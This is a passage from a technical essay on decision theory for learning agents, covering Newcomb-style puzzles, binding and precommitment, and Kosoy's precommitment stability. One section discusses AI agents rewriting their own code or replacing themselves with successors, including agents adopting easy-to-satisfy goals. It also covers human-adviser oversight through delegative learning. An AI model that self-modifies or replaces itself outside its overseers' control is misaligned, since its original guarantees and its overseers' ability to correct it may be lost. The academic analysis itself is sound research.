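Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, offer a rival theory that also avoids complete models of the environment. Its hypotheses don't describe the world. In each decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent also estimates its own reward, and the theory makes two demands:

1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
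2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

An auction can satisfy both demands. Each hypothesis bids up to the amount it promises, but no more than its current wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance that shrinks over time but whose total grows without limit, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another chance.

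Suppose a predictor foresees the agent's choices in the $10 version of Newcomb's problem. One hypothesis recommends one box and promises $10, while another recommends two boxes and promises $11. The first breaks even whenever it wins. When the second wins, it pays more than $10 but gets back only $1, because the opaque box is empty. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest an allowance that, scaled to these payoffs, gives the first hypothesis $11/n in round n and the second $2.75/n. The agent then two-boxes at about rounds 21, 570 and 15,000, and one-boxes in between.

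They prove a general version of this result. If some option guarantees a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, and the agent can efficiently identify both the option and the amount, then the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least that amount. The theory makes no use of the reward an option would have given if the agent had taken it. Learners that minimise regret in hindsight do use it, so after a series of full boxes they would calculate that they could have earned more by taking the other $1 as well.

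The agents generally follow evidential decision theory (EDT), which leads to worse answers in the other puzzles. Like the ordinary learner, they learn to pay the XOR blackmailer and to refuse in counterfactual mugging. In both cases they maximise the reward for the current decision and ignore how their policy affects what happens before that decision or what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way. They could learn the better answer if they chose a policy before the letter or the coin toss, but somebody would have to present the problem in that form. An infra-Bayesian agent with the right model doesn't need the problem to be presented this way.

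Two such agents can learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though each cares only about the current round, but they can also settle on many other outcomes. The theory guarantees each player only the amount it could secure with a fixed action against any opponent, which is $1 in the version with payoffs from $0 to $3.

The theory's advantage is that an agent can meet its requirements with only slightly more computing time than the agent's hypotheses use. The agent can do so in any sequence of decisions, including those in which the environment contains a copy of it. But the guarantees hold only in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues don't specify how fast the agent must learn, so an agent could two-box for the first billion rounds and still meet their standard.

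## What self-modification adds

Agents built on bounded inductive rationality refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, but they could learn to pay if they could choose a policy before the coin toss. An agent that can commit itself in advance can give itself that choice. Kosoy suggested in 2018 that some of the puzzles might need this kind of ability.

A precommitment is an earlier act that fixes what the agent will do later. An agent can precommit through self-modification, by changing its own decision procedure or replacing itself with a successor. It can also precommit by changing its incentives. Someone who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor could deposit $2,000 with a friend, who keeps it if she takes both boxes. Taking the extra $1,000 would then leave her $1,000 worse off, so she would take one box without changing how she decides.

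### Binding before the prediction

In the full-box version of the transparent-box puzzle, the agent may never see the full box that would let it refute a false forecast. Suppose that before each forecast, the agent can pay c dollars to bind itself to taking only box B in that round, and the predictor can see whether it has.

| Policy | True payoff | Payoff the model guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Bind | $1,000,000 − c | $1,000,000 − c |
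| Don't bind, one-box if box B is full | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Don't bind, always two-box | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent with an incomplete model therefore binds itself if c is less than $999,000, and so does a CDT agent that would otherwise take both boxes. Binding makes the contents of box B depend on something the agent has already done instead of on how it would respond to a full box, so the problem is now about the effects of an ordinary act rather than about the agent's policy.

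A learner can discover these effects by trial and error. Suppose binding costs $10,000, and the simple learner from the repeated Newcomb's problem always takes both boxes when it hasn't bound itself. Its estimate for not binding approaches $1,000. The first time it tries binding, it gets $990,000, which raises its estimate for binding from $0 to $495,000. From then on it binds in every round except when it experiments.

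The predictor responds to the binding itself, so it doesn't matter whether it foresees these experiments or knows only how likely they are. Binding pays $989,000 more however often the learner does it. "Always bind" is therefore ratifiable, and Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out the learner settling on it.

The same method works in the other puzzles, but at different speeds. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that binds itself before the toss earns an average of $4,950 a round instead of nothing, and a learner would usually notice this difference within a few rounds. In XOR blackmail, noticing the benefit would take tens of thousands of rounds, as it does for a learner that compares whole policies.

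### Self-modification as a terminal state

The binding in this example expires after each round, so the learner can compare the results and choose differently next time. An agent that rewrites its own code may be unable to undo the change. Kosoy suggested in 2018 that any event that destroys the agent, including a change to its code, could be modelled as a move into a state that it can never leave. The reward for this state is the expected value of what happens after the original agent is gone, including anything a successor achieves.

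Suppose the agent plays the full-box version forever with a discount factor of 0.99, so $1 a round is worth $100 in total. If the agent keeps its code and always two-boxes, its future is worth $100,000. If it replaces itself with a successor that one-boxes, the terminal state is worth $100 million, less the cost of the replacement.

The agent has to know this figure before it acts. Kosoy noted that it isn't obvious how an agent could learn to anticipate such states, since reaching one ends any chance of using the knowledge. Suppose the agent also considers it possible that a bug would make the successor earn nothing. It loses $1,000 a round if it rewrites itself and there is a bug, and $999,000 a round if it doesn't rewrite itself and there is no bug. It can't tell beforehand which world it is in, so no policy has low regret in both.

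A Bayesian agent would rewrite itself if it thought the successor had more than a 0.1% chance of working, but this probability would come from its prior. An agent with a single incomplete model that allows the successor to either work or fail would never rewrite itself, because a rewrite guarantees nothing and staying as it is guarantees $1,000 a round. Experience with temporary binding could teach the agent how the predictor treats bound agents, but not whether the new code works.

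Kosoy's partial answer is delegative reinforcement learning, in which the agent sometimes hands control to a human adviser and learns from the adviser's choices which actions are safe. The agent relies on human judgement where a test would be irreversible. One reader objected that an adviser might not understand what the AI was doing, for instance if it planned to build a nuclear reactor. Kosoy suggested that the adviser, and then the AI, keep a diary of their reasoning. An adviser wouldn't build a reactor without seeing an explanation of how reactors work, so the AI wouldn't either. An AI that wanted to rewrite its own code would have to explain the new code too.

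Earlier formal models treat changes to an agent's code more explicitly. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring study agents similar to AIXI in environments that can read the agent's code. In their "Simpleton Gambit", the environment offers an agent great rewards for turning itself into a simpleton. An agent that cares only about reward has good reason to accept if the offer is high enough. An environment that can read the agent's code could also contain Newcomb's predictor.

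In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues let each action also determine the agent's next policy or goals. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current goals. An agent that judges the future by whatever goals it will have then may simply adopt goals that are easy to satisfy. However, they assume that the environment doesn't respond to the modification itself. This excludes a predictor that reads the new code, which is what gives an agent a reason to bind itself in Newcomb's problem.

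### When binding doesn't help

Binding can come too late to help. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. A CDT agent can't influence this forecast, so it has no reason to bind itself to one-boxing and ends up with $1,000. Similarly, once an agent in counterfactual mugging has seen the coin land heads, binding would only commit it to losing $100. An infra-Bayesian agent with the right model still pays at that point, because its update rule keeps the value of the tails branch.

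The agent may also fail to anticipate the problem. Greene's *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018) raises this objection to Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, in which agents carry out plans they have actually adopted. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent first hears about the predictor after the prediction is made. It has had no chance to adopt a plan, so it takes both boxes.

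One remedy would be to commit to one-boxing in any Newcomb problem that might arise. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, objects that this could backfire. In his example, "Newcomb's Revenge", a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for agents that would take both boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in the Revenge problem, but committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000. If both predictors are always right, the commitment pays only if the agent is at least slightly more likely to meet Newcomb's predictor than the demon.

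A reader replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that such cases may look like Newcomb's problem only because we assume people care about nothing but money. Someone who values her integrity may keep a promise without any special decision theory.

A learner that meets both predictors repeatedly can estimate how common each one is instead of guessing, and choose a policy for the two problems together. Schwarz's objection is strongest against a permanent commitment that an agent makes before it has met either predictor.

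Finally, the agent may have no way to bind itself. A program may lack permission to change its own code, and a person who makes a resolution may later abandon it. Meacham distinguishes binding as an extra option from binding as the willpower to carry out a plan. Willpower alone wouldn't help a strict follower of CDT, because she would have to stop following CDT to carry out a plan to one-box after the forecast.

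### The successor a CDT agent would choose

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself still wouldn't choose a successor that always one-boxes. Suppose it can rewrite itself on Tuesday and will face two separate Newcomb problems on Friday. One predictor made its forecast on Monday, and the other will make its on Wednesday.

The rewrite can influence Wednesday's forecast but not Monday's, so the agent makes its successor one-box in the second problem and two-box in the first. Taking both boxes in the first problem earns the successor $1,000 more, whatever the predictor put in the opaque box. If both predictors are accurate, the successor earns $1,000 from the first problem and $1,000,000 from the second, while an agent that one-boxed in both would earn $2,000,000.

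The successor therefore doesn't follow EDT or FDT. Its rule treats predictors differently depending on whether the rewrite could affect their forecasts, not on when they make them. If Wednesday's predictor works only from a copy of the program made on Monday, a CDT agent has no reason to make its successor one-box there either.

Greene also considers an agent that doesn't know whether the prediction has already happened. Let r be the probability that the prediction is still to come and will depend on the agent's plan. Planning to one-box gains r × $1,000,000 on average and gives up $1,000, so it is worthwhile by causal reasoning only if r is above 0.1%. Below that, the agent plans to take both boxes, even though one-boxers still end up richer.

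### What the wish to bind oneself shows

A CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor wants to become a one-boxer, but CDT will still recommend two-boxing when it has to choose. Defenders of CDT reply that this doesn't make one-boxing rational. If somebody offered $1,000,000 to anyone who believed that 2 + 2 = 5, it might be sensible to take a pill that produced the belief, but the belief would still be false.

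*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) defends a similar view with puzzles that involve infinitely many decisions and no predictor. In one of them, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. As the man leaves Hell, God offers him another day there in return for two more days in Heaven. Accepting always looks worthwhile, so he accepts every time and spends eternity in Hell. If he could bind himself to stop after the thousandth deal, he would spend 1,000 days in Hell and then 2,000 in Heaven.

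Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an agent can't be criticized on decision-theoretic grounds if each of its choices is rational. The agent would benefit from being able to bind itself, but it isn't irrational if it can't.

Meacham generalizes this into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. He shows that the principle would favour EDT over CDT. In one of his examples, from a 2008 paper by Arntzenius, the Yankees play the Red Sox at baseball ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win.

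An EDT agent prefers to win $2 if it hears that it will win, and to lose $1 if it hears that it will lose, so it always bets on the Red Sox. It loses an average of $7 over the series, while a CDT agent bets on the Yankees and gains $7. Under the principle, the EDT agent's loss is excusable because it would bet on the Yankees too if it could bind itself before hearing the prediction. This excuse isn't available to the CDT agent whose choice was predicted before its birth, because binding wouldn't have helped that agent.

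Greene would not count that last case against CDT. Greene argues that if nothing about an agent's decision theory could have influenced the forecast, the case tests whatever produced the agent rather than the agent's own rationality.

Meacham rejects the principle because a problem with a binding option is a different problem from one without it, and an agent's success in one doesn't excuse its failure in the other. He accepts the weaker claim that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding, but some theories can avoid these results. His example is cohesive decision theory, in which an agent does what its initial beliefs would have led it to bind itself to do, without needing an earlier act or willpower.

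Critics asked Meacham why an agent should follow its initial beliefs when it now knows more. He replied that they beg the question if they assume that the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility by current beliefs. He added that the agent's chosen strategy can include responses to new information. His theory is close to updateless decision theory.

Greene denies that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky and Soares. He compares decision theory to a drug trial, in which a researcher has to decide what counts as the treatment. If the treatment is the act, two-boxing does better, because it adds $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box. If the treatment is the theory an agent follows, a theory that recommends one-boxing does better, because it also affects the prediction. On this view, one-boxers and two-boxers are comparing different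 things.

Schwarz accepts that a rational agent would bind itself if it knew about the predictor in time, and has some sympathy for the view that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves. But he argues that a bound agent carries out its earlier plan like an automaton rather than deciding to one-box, so its behaviour doesn't show that one-boxing is a rational decision.

This distinction matters less to the designer of a learning agent, because the agent collects the same reward either way. An agent's wish to bind itself still matters to the designer, because if the agent's decision theory leads it to replace itself, any guarantee proved for the original agent may not hold for its successor.

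### Precommitment stability

Kosoy's 2025 comparison of decision theories used FDT as the standard. To avoid relying on FDT's counterfactuals, which she considers ill-defined, she proposed another standard, stability to precommitments. The test gives an agent the option to begin a problem by binding itself to a policy, after which it makes no further decisions. A decision theory is precommitment-stable if, in this enlarged problem, at least one of the policies that are optimal under it doesn't use the option. According to the theory, the agent then has nothing to gain by binding itself.

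Kosoy states that EDT is stable if the enlarged problem is "formally causal", meaning that any outcome compatible with two policies has the same probability under both. The original Newcomb's problem satisfies this because each outcome includes the agent's choice, so no outcome is compatible with both one-boxing and two-boxing. XOR blackmail doesn't satisfy it. A sound house with no letter is compatible with both paying and refusing, but its probability is zero if the agent's policy is to pay and 99% if its policy is to refuse. If an EDT agent can bind itself in XOR blackmail, its only optimal policy is to bind itself to refuse.

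For CDT, Kosoy first required that the outcome depend only on what is causally downstream of the agent's decisions. She later called this treatment problematic. It used a setup from her method for translating FDT problems into CDT problems, which has one policy the agent actually follows and another it only considers. In the new setting, the role of the policy the agent follows was unclear.

Her corrected version uses a causal graph, in which arrows show what directly affects what. The precommitment comes first. If the agent binds itself, it follows its plan and makes no later decisions. CDT is stable if the precommitment directly affects only the agent's later decisions and actions. A predictor that sees whether the agent has bound itself violates this condition, because the precommitment then directly affects the forecast.

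The condition guarantees stability, but CDT can also be stable without it. In XOR blackmail, for example, the blackmailer may respond to a precommitment, yet a CDT agent gains nothing from making one because it would refuse to pay anyway.

Stability also doesn't guarantee success. If Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast before the agent can bind itself, the precommitment can't causally affect the forecast. CDT is then stable, but the agent still gets only $1,000. The test shows whether an agent would want to replace its decision theory, but it doesn't show whether another theory would have earned more.

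For DDT, the infra-Bayesian decision rule, the condition is a version of pseudocausality for problems with a binding option. Kosoy states that idealised DDT is stable in all such problems. She expects a similar result for ordinary DDT when the problem repeats, but hasn't stated it formally. She also shows how to translate EDT and CDT problems into DDT problems. If a problem meets her condition for EDT or her corrected condition for CDT, ordinary DDT is stable in the translated problem even without repetition.

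### Which puzzles still need binding

The table below compares how much each agent could gain per round by binding itself for free before the prediction. It assumes that the agent foresees the problem and that the predictor responds to the binding. For DDT, the gain is the increase in guaranteed reward after many rounds with the right model.

| Puzzle | CDT | EDT | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $999,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
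| XOR blackmail | Nothing | $990 | Nothing |
| Counterfactual mugging | $4,950 | $4,950 | Nothing |
| Transparent boxes, empty-box version | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | Nothing |
| Transparent boxes, full-box version | $999,000 | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Full-box version with 1% noise | $989,000 | $989,000 | Nothing |
| Self-coordination | Up to $1 | Up to $1 | Almost nothing |
| Self-prisoner's dilemma | $1 | Up to $1 | Nothing |

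The empty-box version isn't pseudocausal, so Kosoy's result doesn't cover it. But a DDT agent already guarantees itself $1,001,000 there, the most anyone can get.

In short games, binding can be valuable even where the table shows no gain. In self-coordination, a DDT agent that always presses the same button earns at most $2 less over the whole game than it would at $4 a round, so it would never pay more than $2 to bind itself. In the noisy full-box version, however, the guarantee after 1,000 rounds is about $964,000 a round, so binding for all 1,000 rounds is worth about $36 million. If the predictor fills the box by mistake only once in a million times, binding for the same number of rounds is worth about $998 million.

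With a perfect predictor, the full-box version is the only one of these puzzles in which a DDT agent still needs to bind itself no matter how long it plays. Adding a free binding act also makes this puzzle stable in the sense of Gelb's convergence theorem. Binding is then one of the optimal policies, and any policy that leads only to outcomes compatible with binding must also bind and earn $1,000,000.

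If binding costs c dollars, the best policy is to one-box without binding, so the puzzle remains unstable. A DDT agent still prefers to bind if c is below $999,000, but it then earns c dollars less per round than the best policy. With a permanent commitment, the agent would pay c only once, but it would need to know that the commitment works before trying it.
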